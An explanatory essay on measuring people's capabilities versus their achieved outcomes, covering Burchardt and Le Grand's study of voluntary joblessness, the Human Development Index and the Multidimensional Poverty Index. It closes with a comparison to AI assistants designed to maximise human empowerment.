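Burchardt and Le Grand began by assuming that everyone without a job had chosen not to work, and then removed from that group people who faced constraints. They used a regression to predict each person's chance of having a job from characteristics that she could not easily change. They provisionally classed a person without a job as voluntarily out of work if her predicted chance was at least average for her sex. They then added more characteristics in stages, starting with those that people control least.

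| Characteristics treated as constraints | Men without jobs classed as voluntary | Women without jobs classed as voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Age, ethnicity and parents' social class | 35% | 50% |
| Also health | 25% | 47% |
| Also education and work experience | 20% | 31% |
| Also local unemployment, housing and family | 20% | 25% |

In the first row, 43 per cent of the men who seemed to have chosen not to work were disabled. In the last row, which allows for their health, only 5 per cent were.

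The average employment rate for each sex is also an awkward cutoff. About 80 per cent of the men and 68 per cent of the women had jobs, so a woman with a 70 per cent chance of working counted as likely to have a job, while a man with a 78 per cent chance did not. Even among men with a 90 per cent chance, one in ten will be out of work, perhaps because of bad luck. The regression cannot detect a shortage of jobs that affects everybody, a limitation it shares with other comparisons between people.

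Burchardt and Le Grand therefore repeated the exercise from the opposite assumption, that nobody had chosen to be out of work. They then counted full-time students as voluntarily out of work, along with people who said they would not like a regular paid job, even for a few hours a week. They did not accept that answer from people who were disabled, had signs of mental illness or spent at least 35 hours a week caring for someone, because these circumstances might have shaped what they wanted. By this method, 39 per cent of men without jobs were voluntarily out of work, about twice the share from the regression.

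Combining the two methods gives four groups:

| | Good predicted chance of a job | Poor predicted chance of a job |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as not wanting work | Men 8%, women 13% | Men 31%, women 29% |
| Classed as wanting work | Men 9%, women 11% | Men 52%, women 47% |

Only the 8 per cent of men and 13 per cent of women in the top left are voluntarily out of work by both methods. Most people without jobs face constraints, but the share depends on how one treats those in the top right, who have poor prospects and don't want a job. They seem to lack an option that they don't miss, like Maria, who doesn't want the car she could never afford. Counting them as constrained raises the constrained share of men without jobs from 52 to 83 per cent.

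That figure is probably too high, because a common choice can also look like a constraint in the regression. About 22 per cent of the men with poor predicted chances described themselves as students, which suggests that students make up more than half of the men in the top right. Their predicted chances are poor partly because so many people their age are studying. A 19-year-old who could easily get a job in a shop but prefers university may therefore seem unable to work.

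### What the stated reason adds

Burchardt and Le Grand's results also show that researchers who relied on behaviour alone would struggle to tell men who wanted work from men who did not. Among jobless men with good prospects, the two groups had almost the same average predicted chance of employment, 92 and 91 per cent, and their behaviour and recorded circumstances barely distinguished them. But the men who wanted work had an average household income of £1,455 a month, compared with £2,327 for the others, so they were much less able to manage without a job.

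Two-thirds of these men had looked for work in the previous four weeks, so they were probably not exaggerating their wish for a job. As in Burchardt's 2005 study, their answer suggests that they faced a restriction that the regression did not capture, although some may just have been unlucky.

A researcher who judged whether people want work by whether they had looked for it, rather than by what they say, would overlook many of the most restricted, because people who expect to be turned down have less reason to apply. Of the men classed as wanting work who had poor prospects, only 26 per cent had looked for it. The figure may be higher for men who said they wanted a job, because the group seems to include disabled men and carers who said they did not want one but whom Burchardt and Le Grand classed as wanting work.

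People's later behaviour offers another check. *How many labour force states?*, which uses the same British panel, divides people without jobs into those seeking work, those still attached to the labour market and those voluntarily out of work. Official statistics combine the last two groups as "economically inactive", but these groups moved between work and other situations at significantly different rates.

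### Choice and constraint in bad jobs

A person with a job may also have had little choice. Stated reasons are especially controversial in the debate over insecure work such as app-based delivery. In *Bad jobs*, Stephens notes that industry groups defend such work by citing workers' high job satisfaction and their stated reasons for taking it, which suggest that they had alternatives. Stephens rejects satisfaction as a measure of workers' freedom, partly because of evidence that people in low-quality jobs adapt their preferences.

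He instead classifies British workers by what their circumstances would allow, using evidence on their households, assets, skills, social class and work histories. The data come from Understanding Society, a large household survey, and cover 2010 to 2022. A separate index measures the quality of their current jobs, so he can look at how much choice people in bad jobs have, and how that differs by sex, by ethnic group and over time.

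Stephens distinguishes the freedom to do other paid work from the freedom to live well without paid work. Suppose four couriers do the same job for the same pay. A graduate with a well-paid partner could find a better job or stop working. A qualified electrician who supports three children could change jobs but could not stop working. A man of 60 with a paid-off house and a private pension could stop, but no other employer wants him. A young man with no savings or qualifications can do neither. If we classed each courier's situation as either choice or constraint, we would have to pick one label for the electrician and one for the older man, although each has a freedom that the other lacks.

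This method does not depend on how couriers feel about their work, so the young man counts as constrained even if he has learned to like it. But, as with the choice models, the result depends on which characteristics the researcher treats as signs of freedom. The graduate may have applied for fifty other jobs and been rejected because of her accent. Her degree and her partner's income would still make her look free, and the researcher would discover the rejections only by asking her why she became a courier.

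### When one cause shapes both wants and options

Asking people why they go without something works best when their wants and their options have separate causes, but in family life the causes often overlap. In Burchardt and Le Grand's full regression, having a child under three lowers a woman's chance of employment by 45 percentage points and a man's by 7. They treat the whole effect as a constraint, but it combines the cost of childcare, employers' attitudes, the belief that mothers should stay at home, and some mothers' wish to do so.

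Suppose a woman at home with a baby says that she doesn't want a job. The regression will probably give her a poor chance of employment and class her as constrained, while the method based on her answer will class her as choosing not to work. If another woman gave the same answer while looking after her disabled father for 35 hours a week, Burchardt and Le Grand would disregard it and class her as constrained under both methods. They treat the two answers differently because their measure of caring hours leaves out ordinary childcare, although both women may feel that they are doing their duty.

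Burchardt and Le Grand accept that control is a matter of degree. They think a lifelong smoker has less control over the wish to smoke than a young person has over the wish to wear jeans to job interviews, because an addiction is hard to break. They also think people have less control over the belief that they must care for a sick relative than over a superstition about when to apply for jobs, because the surrounding culture strongly supports the duty to care. This is sensible, but it means that researchers cannot tell whether someone had a choice just from a sincere statement of what she wants.

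Past choices cause a similar difficulty. The regression treats a person's work experience as a constraint, although experience partly reflects how much she has wanted to work. A man who avoided jobs for twenty years may now be unable to get one. If an interviewer asks why he is out of work, "nobody will hire me" and "I never wanted to work" could both be true.

Which answer matters depends on the purpose. Burchardt and Le Grand argue that when describing what he can do now, his lack of experience counts as a restriction, regardless of how he got there. Deciding how far he is responsible would require knowing what choices he had at the time, and they suggest giving less weight to decisions made long ago. They chose to describe people's current options and published the results for every set of constraints, so that readers can use the set that fits their own view of what people control.

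## Why many studies measure outcomes instead

Few surveys ask people why they go without something. Most researchers who apply Sen's approach record what people have achieved and treat it as a guide to what they could have achieved. Ballon (2013), in *The selection of functionings and capabilities*, reviewed twenty quantitative applications in welfare economics and listed only three as studies of capability: Krishnakumar's model of countries, the study of Bolivian schoolchildren, and the British questionnaire by Anand and van Hees. Of these, only Anand and van Hees asked people about their options. The other two studies used models to infer capability from achievements.

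A 1990 Belgian study of unemployed people came close to measuring capabilities. According to Saith, it used the kind of questionnaire that asks people whether they feel deprived by a shortfall or had any alternatives, but Ballon classes the results as functionings. Other researchers have used the word "capability" for something else. The economist Stephan Klasen described his index of deprivation in South Africa as a capability measure, although its 14 components, such as years of schooling and type of toilet, are achievements and resources.

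More than three decades after Sen's first lecture, Silva-Leander (2011) wrote in *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom* that practitioners "have yet to measure a capability set". This is true of complete sets, though Burchardt's combinations of free time and income describe a set for two functionings. Silva-Leander counts Burchardt's work among the attempts that fall short.

### The Human Development Index

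The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index since 1990. Ballon lists the four indicators it has used since 2010: life expectancy at birth, the average years of schooling of adults, the years of schooling a child can expect, and national income per head. UNDP converts them into scores between 0 and 1 for health, education and income, and combines the three scores with a geometric mean:

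index = cube root of (health × education × income).

Suppose life expectancy in a country is 72 years. For the Human Development Index, UNDP scores 20 years as 0 and 85 years as 1, so the country's health score is 52/65, or 0.80. Children can expect 12 years of schooling out of a maximum of 18, and adults have had 7.5 out of a maximum of 15. These education scores are 0.67 and 0.50, which average 0.58. An income of $10,000 scores 0.70 on a logarithmic scale that runs from $100 to $75,000. The index is the cube root of 0.80 × 0.58 × 0.70, or 0.69.

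Income is a resource, and the other three indicators are outcomes or projections of outcomes. Life expectancy is good evidence about options because, as Sen argued, nearly everyone who can live longer does. Schooling is weaker evidence. A country where most people leave school at 18 for jobs they like will score lower than one where they study until 22, even if universities in both countries would admit them all. The index also describes whole countries, so it cannot show which people lack options.

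### The global Multidimensional Poverty Index

UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative have published the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) since 2010. It assesses each household on ten indicators of health, education and living standards. In a hypothetical household, a couple live with their two children and the husband's mother. The grandmother is undernourished, the ten-year-old son is out of school, and the family cooks on a wood fire.

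| Indicator | Weight | Is this household deprived? | What the indicator records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | 1/6 | Yes | Outcome |
| Child mortality | 1/6 | No | Outcome |
| Years of schooling | 1/6 | No | Outcome |
| School attendance | 1/6 | Yes | Outcome |
| Cooking fuel | 1/18 | Yes | Resource |
| Sanitation | 1/18 | No | Resource |
| Drinking water | 1/18 | No | Resource |
| Electricity | 1/18 | No | Resource |
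| Housing | 1/18 | No | Resource |
| Assets | 1/18 | No | Resource |

The household's deprivation score is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/18, or 38.9 per cent. The poverty threshold is one-third, so all five members count as poor. If the boy went back to school, the score would fall to 22.2 per cent and no one in the household would count as poor. The reasons for the deprivations do not affect the score. The grandmother may be fasting, and the boy may be at home because the school turned him away or because his father wants him to herd goats.

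Alkire (2015), in *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy*, sets out the method behind the index, which she developed with Foster. The final figure is

MPI = H × A,

where H is the share of people who are poor and A is their average deprivation score. If a fifth of a country's people are poor and their scores average 50 per cent, the index is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. If some of the poor then lose their water supply, A rises and so does the index, although the number of poor people stays the same. This gives governments a reason to help the poorest even when the help will not lift them over the threshold.

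UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) counts 1.2 billion poor people among the 6.3 billion inhabitants of 108 countries, so H is 18.9 per cent. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that 617 million of the poor are children and that the total is 51.5 million higher than in the previous update, the first rise since the index began. Population growth accounts for part of the rise, according to The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026).

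The four outcomes make up two-thirds of the weight and the six resources make up the rest. The resources are closer to options in one respect, since a family with electricity can decide whether to use it. But a family can also decide against having electricity, and it would look the same in the data as a family that the grid does not reach.

### Data, cost and comparability

Researchers often rely on outcomes for practical reasons. Alkire points out that most available data describe achieved functionings. Ballon found that researchers chose their indicators in several ways, some from philosophers' lists and others by statistical methods, but that the available data limited them all. One Belgian study used 54 of the 800 questions in an existing household survey. When the economist Shelley Phipps compared young children in Canada, Norway and the United States, she could use only questions that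 all three national surveys had asked in the same way. This left ten indicators, including low birth weight and asthma.

Asking people about their capabilities would make comparisons between countries harder, because even people in the same country understand "able to" differently. Children's weights can be compared across languages without this problem, though surveyors still have to measure them accurately.

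Measuring outcomes also costs less. The MPI uses surveys that governments and international agencies already run, while Anand's group had to write its own capability questionnaire. Translating and testing something similar in 108 countries would be a large undertaking. But researchers could learn a good deal without a full questionnaire. A follow-up question like the one in Britain's Family Resources Survey could show whether the ten-year-old in the example is out of school because of the fees, the distance or having to tend his father's goats.

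Officials also need measures they can explain and break down by region or ethnic group. Alkire reports that Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Bhutan have used official poverty indices of this type. Officials would find it much harder to defend a capability score that changes when an economist moves health from one equation to another.

The reasons for measuring outcomes don't make outcomes good evidence of what people could do. Robeyns suggests drawing up an ideal list of capabilities before looking at the data, then cutting it down to what researchers can measure. Readers can then see what the final list leaves out.

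### Hunger and political participation

Some researchers defend measuring outcomes on principle. Their simplest argument is that almost nobody freely chooses to be malnourished, so severe malnutrition shows that a person could not eat properly. The outcome is then a proxy indicator, an observable measure used in place of the capability it is assumed to track.

*Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (Robeyns, 2017) quotes three situations that Rod Hick and Tania Burchardt distinguish. Sometimes a difference in outcomes can only reflect a difference in capability, as when someone is the victim of an assault. Sometimes preferences may play a part, but policymakers can reasonably ignore them. In other cases, researchers need more evidence before they can say anything about capability. Ballon summarises a related test that Alkire proposed in her doctoral thesis. Under this test, being well nourished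 can indicate a basic capability, but campaigning for a political party cannot, because the functioning must, among other things, meet a basic need and not depend on an unusual ability or interest.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 adults in a country cannot get enough to eat, and another 100 cannot take part in politics because of, say, threats or a disability. Of those who can eat enough, 1 per cent go hungry by choice, while 70 per cent of those who can take part in politics choose not to.

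| Per 1,000 adults | Eating enough | Taking part in politics |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot | 100 | 100 |
| Can, but choose not to | 9 | 630 |
| Total who do not | 109 | 730 |
| Share of these who cannot | 92% | 14% |
| Total who do not, if the number who cannot doubles | 208 | 760 |

A researcher who assumes that people lack the capability to do whatever they don't do will be right about 92 per cent of adults who don't eat properly, but only 14 per cent of people who stay out of politics.

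The political proxy also fails as a measure of change. If repression doubled the number of people who could not take part, the number of non-participants would rise by only 4 per cent, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a dull election. By contrast, if hunger doubled, the number of undernourished adults would rise by 91 per cent. Comparisons between countries can also go wrong. In a neighbouring country where only 50 adults in 1,000 cannot take part but 80 per cent of the others are uninterested, 810 would stay out of politics, so that country would look worse on outcomes alone even though it is freer.

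The hunger proxy works because involuntary hunger is far more common in this country than fasting. It would be much less reliable in a rich country where 5 adults in 1,000 cannot get enough to eat. If 1 per cent of the others still went hungry by choice, that would add about 10 people, and only a third of undernourished adults would lack the capability. Defenders of measuring outcomes therefore need to show that abstainers are few compared with the people who have no choice, not just few overall.

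This condition becomes harder to meet as countries grow richer. Saith notes that basic nutrition and schooling vary little between people in industrialised countries, so studies of poverty there may have to look at things like holidays, cultural activities and entertaining friends, which many people happily do without.

### Combining several deprivations

Alkire argues that the poverty threshold in an index like the MPI can allow for people who choose to go without something. She assumes that most people would reach the minimum level of each functioning if they could, and that researchers can predict roughly how many would refrain. Researchers can then set the threshold high enough that someone who gives up one or two things by choice does not count as poor. For example, a household whose only deprivation is a fasting member has an MPI score of 16.7 per cent, well below the one-third threshold.

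Under these assumptions, the index is a partial measure of what Alkire calls unfreedom. She relates it to Pattanaik and Xu's rule, which ranks sets by the number of options they contain, except that researchers add up the important things a person lacks instead of the options they have.

Requiring several deprivations filters out many abstainers. If 1 per cent of families who could avoid a given deprivation choose it, and their choices are unrelated, only one family in 10,000 will choose any particular pair. But choices often go together. A religious community might reject electricity, modern stoves and most machines, and take its children out of school at twelve. A prosperous family in this community would be deprived in electricity, cooking fuel, assets and school attendance. Its score would be 3/18 + 1/6, or one-third, so it would count as poor.

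The threshold can also hide restrictions. If a woman's in-laws keep her short of food in an otherwise comfortable house, her household gets the same score as the family with the fasting member, and neither counts as poor. Alkire accepts that the method allows everyone the same amount of abstention when the true amount varies, and that the results can only be roughly accurate. Her argument is most convincing for people with very high scores, since few families would choose to have a malnourished child, no schooling and dirty water at once.

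### Children, mistakes and other people's choices

For some people, outcomes are the right thing to measure even when their options are known. If a toddler goes hungry because she refused lunch, her refusal doesn't excuse her parents. Robeyns writes that all capability theorists agree on this for infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who cannot make complex choices. Alkire adds people in intensive care.

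Just over half of the people UNDP counts as poor are children, so this argument covers a large part of the MPI. It also changes how to read the religious family's score. The parents chose how they live, but their twelve-year-old did not choose to leave school, so the index may be right about her even if it is wrong about them. The argument weakens as children grow up, because a fifteen-year-old boy who leaves school for an apprenticeship has made a choice that deserves some weight, even if he later regrets it.

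Robeyns extends the point to adults, who also make systematic mistakes against their own interests. Suppose a woman can join a good pension scheme at work but never gets round to filling in the form, and is poor at 70. Some philosophers would hold her responsible, but Robeyns points out that we often can't find out why someone made a bad decision, and so can't tell whether they were at fault.

One person's outcome can also be part of another person's capability. Robeyns gives the example of vaccination. A baby too young for the measles vaccine is safe only if enough other people have had it. If every family in town could get the vaccine but a third decided against it, figures on access would show no problem, but the baby would still be at risk. The share of people vaccinated, which is an outcome, is therefore a better measure of her capability to avoid measles than the number of clinics.

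These arguments justify studying outcomes, but not treating them as a substitute for information about options. Robeyns concludes that the choice between functionings and capabilities depends on the purpose of a study and the moral principles behind it. We would want to know both that the woman without a pension is poor and that she once had a way to avoid poverty, because automatic enrolment would help people like her but not people whose employers offer no scheme.

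### Pushing people into options they do not want

Critics of outcome measures worry about how governments will use them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that public policy should aim at capability, so a government should ensure that people have enough to eat but leave them free to fast. A government judged by outcomes has a reason to discourage fasting too.

Suppose that of 100 lone parents, 50 have jobs, 20 want one but cannot find childcare, and 30 would rather stay at home with their children. Opening nurseries would let the 20 work and raise employment to 70. Cutting benefits might force 25 of the 30 into jobs, which would raise employment to 75 but leave the 20 without childcare. Judged by employment alone, the benefit cut is the better policy, although it removes an option from 30 people and gives nobody a new one.

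Saith makes a similar point by comparing a free person with a prisoner who is equally well fed and clothed but has far fewer options. A French government commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi observed in 2009 that people may do well because a benevolent dictator has made good choices for them.

One reply is that a government can measure an outcome without forcing it on anyone. Officials can count hungry people and respond by making food cheaper. This is persuasive for hunger because nearly all hungry people want to eat, so offering food is also the easiest way to reduce the number who are hungry. It is much less persuasive for employment among lone parents, because so many of those without jobs do not want one.

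Robeyns offers a different defence, that some pressure on people is unavoidable or fair. People need some education and mental health to be able to choose at all, so a government that cares about choice has to promote these as achievements. A welfare state may also ask something of the people it supports, such as learning the main local language well enough to hold a job. But Robeyns adds that the government would then have to distinguish people who could learn the language and do not from those who cannot, which can be very hard in practice. The defence therefore requires information about what people are able to do, which outcome measures leave out.

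When few people abstain from an activity by choice, outcomes are a fairly accurate proxy for people's options, and a target based on outcomes risks coercing few people. Many people choose not to do paid work or take part in politics, however, so outcomes in these areas are poor evidence about options, and targets based on them can do real harm.

### Measuring autonomy instead of options

Silva-Leander thinks that researchers who measure only outcomes give up too much, since it is unclear what their version of the capability approach adds to the older "basic needs" approach, which already looked at health, nutrition and education. But Silva-Leander also thinks measuring options is hopeless. Economists who infer options from behaviour have to assume that people are predictable, but Sen rejected the idea that people consistently maximise their own well-being. People can also think of new things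 to do, so no observer could list everything open to them.

Both objections are overstated. Dagsvik's models require only that the probabilities of people's choices be stable. Researchers cannot list all of a person's options, but they don't need a complete list to tell fasting from starving.

Silva-Leander's alternative comes from Immanuel Kant, who saw freedom as autonomy, or living by laws one gives oneself. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens. This leaves him with fewer options, but he is carrying out his own plan. Nuns who take a vow of poverty do something similar. An outcome measure might count them as deprived, and a measure of options would record a loss, but Silva-Leander considers them to be exercising their freedom.

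Autonomy in this sense has an internal side, which is the knowledge and reasoning to set goals and the willpower to keep to them. It also has an external side, which is having the resources to act on those goals and not being prevented from using them. If a person intentionally achieves something valuable, she must have had all of these, so the achievement is evidence of her freedom. Researchers would therefore have to establish that an outcome was intended and that it is valuable by an agreed standard, such as a human rights convention.

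The difficulty is identifying people's intentions. A gift to charity looks the same whether the donor is generous or wants praise. People may not know their own motives either. Silva-Leander mentions women who support female genital mutilation after suffering it themselves, and concedes that this difficulty may be insurmountable for comparisons between individuals.

Silva-Leander therefore turns to countries, whose decisions are public. Suppose that 95 per cent of children in each of two countries finish primary school. In one, an elected parliament made schooling compulsory after a long debate, and in the other, a general did so by decree. Under this proposal, only the first country's result counts as an expression of its people's freedom. Researchers would assess both what a country has achieved and how free and fair its decisions were.

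This would add something the Human Development Index lacks, and information on elections and laws is fairly easy to get. It would not help the survey team with its undernourished women, though, because the team cannot learn from a fair election which of them is fasting. A parliament can also restrict people who voted against it, and a law that keeps a minority out of certain jobs can hardly be called that minority's self-restraint.

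The proposal also depends on what options people had. Silva-Leander accepts that an act has moral worth only if the person could originally have chosen otherwise, which is a counterfactual. Silva-Leander also lists low turnout among the flaws that researchers should consider when judging a democracy, and argues that such flaws are observable. But turnout alone does not show whether people could have voted. It would be the same if half the adults in a country stayed at home because they had no interest in the election or because the nearest polling station was a day's walk away.

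## The same measurement problem in AI that aims to empower people

Some AI researchers want to build assistants that increase what people are able to do. Such an assistant needs an estimate of a person's options, including the ones she does not take. Economists need the same estimate to measure capability. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) name Sen's approach as the inspiration for their measure of human power. The other parallels between the two fields, including the example of a house with four rooms, are inferences from how the methods work, not claims by their designers.

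### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant normally has to work out what someone wants before it can help her, and it can get this wrong. In an example from *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment" (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), a robot controls four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. The robot wrongly infers that she is heading for B and opens only that one. Du and colleagues proposed that it should open both B and C, so that she can use either. It would leave A and D shut, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

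They measured the person's options by her empowerment, a quantity that the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world:

empowerment = the largest I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S given A).

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is the state some steps later, and H measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The second line gives the information as the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known.

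A light switch that always works gives a person 1 bit. If the lamp does the opposite of what she chose a tenth of the time, she has 0.53 bits, and if it comes on at random, she has none. The formula measures how much influence she could have, so she doesn't have to behave in the way that gives the largest value.

If every action has one certain outcome, knowing the person's actions removes all uncertainty about the resulting state. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*. Two reachable states give 1 bit, four give 2 bits and eight give 3 bits. In this case, empowerment ranks situations exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule ranks sets of options.

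### Four rooms and a ramp

Suppose a woman lives in a house with four rooms, two of them up a short flight of stairs. Her assistant has a record of her movements. She spends equal time in the two lower rooms and has never gone into the upper ones. The assistant could install a ramp.

If she can't climb the stairs, she can reach two rooms, and the ramp would raise her empowerment from 1 bit to 2. If she climbs stairs easily but dislikes the upper rooms, she already has 2 bits and the ramp adds nothing. A model that counts the rooms she visits will compute 1 bit in both cases.

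The assistant's designers could make an assumption about her abilities instead of counting visits.

| Basis of the estimate, before the ramp | She cannot climb the stairs | She dislikes the upper rooms |
|---|---|---|
| True empowerment | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Rooms she has visited | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Assumption that she can climb stairs | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Assumption that she cannot | 1 bit | 1 bit |

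Each of the three estimates is right in one case and wrong in the other. An assistant that assumes she can climb stairs avoids mistaking a dislike for a restriction, but it would never build the ramp for someone who needs it. Her movements fit both cases, much as a 40 per cent activity rate fitted two explanations in the choice models, so the assistant needs separate information about her mobility.

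### Assistants that assume what people can do

In their first experiment, Du and colleagues trapped a simulated person behind blocks that only a robot could move. The robot simulated 1,000 sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. The simulations let the person move into any adjacent free space, whatever her goal or habits. This method would count rooms she dislikes, but also rooms she could not enter for a reason missing from the simulation.

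When four blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid, the empowerment robot enabled her to reach her goal in all 100 trials. A robot that inferred her goal also succeeded every time if it had only two candidate goals and one was correct. Its success rate fell to 55 per cent when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50 per cent when every space was a candidate. It failed when it put a block on the goal. Because the empowerment robot did not guess her goal, the person needed an average of 4.8 steps with it, compared with 2.57 with the robot that chose correctly between two goals.

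Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a program that could override their controls. Computing empowerment took too long, so the program simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how much the end points varied. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this program, compared with 17 per cent when its training ignored empowerment. They also said it made the task easier and gave them more control, but the difference in reported control was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

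The variance of end points is a rough substitute for the number of options. Two rooms 10 metres apart have a variance of 25, while four rooms in a row, 1 metre apart, have a variance of 1.25, even though they offer more options. The aim of empowering people also caused a problem when the designers gave it too much weight, because the program then kept the spacecraft hovering, where it was easy to control, and prevented people from landing.

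Heitzig and Potham define people's power by the goals they could reach. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability that the person would achieve it if she tried, reduced somewhat if it would take her a long time. Her power is

power = log₂(sum of C^ζ over all possible goals),

where C is that probability and ζ is a number greater than 1, for which they suggest 2. If the goals are the four rooms and delays don't matter, this gives the same 1 bit and 2 bits as empowerment. It can also describe a resident who manages the stairs only half the time. Her sum is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, so her power is 1.32 bits.

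Since C is the probability of success if she tried, a room counts in full even if she never wants to go there. This measure comes closer than the other AI measures to valuing a capability set. However, we can't tell from her movements how likely she would be to manage stairs she never attempts, so those probabilities have to come from a model of her behaviour.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with a simulated person behind a locked door. The robot did not know which square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The designers had specified how she makes decisions, including how often she acts out of habit and how reliably she otherwise chooses good actions. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can expand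 a person's options when it has a suitable model of her, but not that it could learn the model from a real person.

Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note that their results apply to a real person only as far as the model of that person is accurate.

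### Assistants that learn from what people do

Other researchers estimate effective empowerment, which is how much influence people have when they act as they normally do. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call the original measure potential empowerment and point out that people sometimes confuse the two. A hiker on a mountain top has high potential empowerment because many trails lead down, but her effective empowerment depends on which trails she takes.

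The resident who divides her time equally between two rooms has 1 bit of effective empowerment whether or not she can climb the stairs. If she went to the kitchen nine times out of ten, the figure would be 0.47 bits, and if she always went there it would be zero, even though her options would be the same. Methods based on effective empowerment therefore measure which rooms she visits rather than which rooms she could visit, and so resemble the outcome measures that economists use in place of capability.

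Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) chose effective empowerment in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* because the available data come from people's current behaviour, and because they wanted to help people reach the states they want, not every possible state. The second reason is sensible for an assistant with limited time, since a resident who dislikes the upper rooms would gain nothing from a ramp. But a resident's past movements cannot show whether she dislikes those rooms or would go upstairs if she could.

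The method trains two predictors of future states, only one of which is given the person's latest action. The more the action improves the prediction, the higher the assistant's reward. The assistant learns by trial and error while the person acts, which partly makes up for the weakness of the records. If it happened to install the ramp and the resident started using the upper rooms, her effective empowerment would rise, and so would the assistant's reward.

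Myers and colleagues tested the method in Du's grid with up to ten blocks, and in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. The method did better than Du's in all but the easiest grid. In a cramped Overcooked kitchen, it scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for an assistant that acted at random and 39.2 for one that inferred the person's preferences. The tests used only simulated people, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently.

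They also proved that, under certain assumptions, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for people's average reward. One assumption is that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The result concerns an average over these goals, so it cannot show whether the ramp would help this particular resident.

Even researchers who use effective empowerment can wrongly credit it with detecting unused options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) describe two agents locked in separate rooms, one of which has a key. They write that the agent with the key has more effective empowerment even if it chooses not to leave. That description fits potential empowerment, but their formula for effective empowerment uses the agents' actual behaviour, so a key that is never used would add nothing to it.

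Ji and colleagues know of no method that can maximise potential empowerment in large, continuous environments, although many methods can maximise effective empowerment in them. AI researchers thus face a choice similar to the one Sen described between relevance and usability, and they have mostly chosen usability.

### Language models and predictable text

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied effective empowerment to an assistant that suggests code. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence over the result while she is writing predictable text, so the assistant should write those parts and stop when she has a real decision to make.

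To find that point, a pre-trained language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of text. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 98, 95, 90 and 50 per cent. The first three together have a probability of 84 per cent, and adding the fourth lowers it to 42 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, close to the one in the simulations, the assistant learns to suggest three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

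The training data contained 4,138 programming questions, each with a solution attempted by a language model. Both the solution text and the estimate of how predictable it was therefore came from models of programmers rather than from the people the assistant would help.

In simulations, one version of the assistant more than doubled the share of problems solved at the first attempt, compared with the strongest alternative. Ellis and colleagues then compared the assistant with an untrained model limited to short suggestions in a study with 18 people. Fourteen preferred the empowerment assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent for the other model, and deleted less of what they accepted.

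These results are good evidence that the assistant is useful, but they don't show that people had more options. Its suggestions were about half as long as the other model's, which may be why people preferred it. Brevity is less likely to explain the simulated results, because there the assistant also beat models limited to short suggestions.

Predictable text can also involve a choice. A programmer may always start a program the same way even though she knows five others, and the method would treat those lines as leaving her little to decide. This is the visited-rooms error again, but it does little harm here because she can reject the suggestion. A choice that is hard to predict can also matter very little, such as whether she names a variable "total" or "sum", which doesn't change what the program does.

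*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses effective empowerment to assess AI agents themselves. It estimates effective empowerment from records of what the agents did and treats it as a proxy for their capability. An agent that could do a task but did not attempt it would get too low a score, for the same reason as the resident.

### Options that make no difference

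Even a correct count of reachable states can be a poor guide to what would help someone. Suppose the assistant could give the resident who can't climb stairs either the ramp or a lamp with 16 colours. With the lamp, she could reach 32 combinations of room and colour, which is 5 bits of empowerment. The ramp would give her only 2 bits, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the lamp. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that such an assistant can choose to give people influence over irrelevant details rather than an arrangement that would let them achieve every goal they might have.

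Heitzig and Potham's measure would favour the ramp if the list of possible goals contained rooms and not colours. Someone has to draw up that list, just as economists have to decide which functionings matter. Their measure also allows for people being overwhelmed by choice. If every option leads to a different goal, the best number to offer is about

(exp(β) − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where β describes how reliably the person picks the option she wants. With ζ = 2, she should get about 6 options if β is 2 and 19 if β is 3. Maximising empowerment would mean offering as many as possible.

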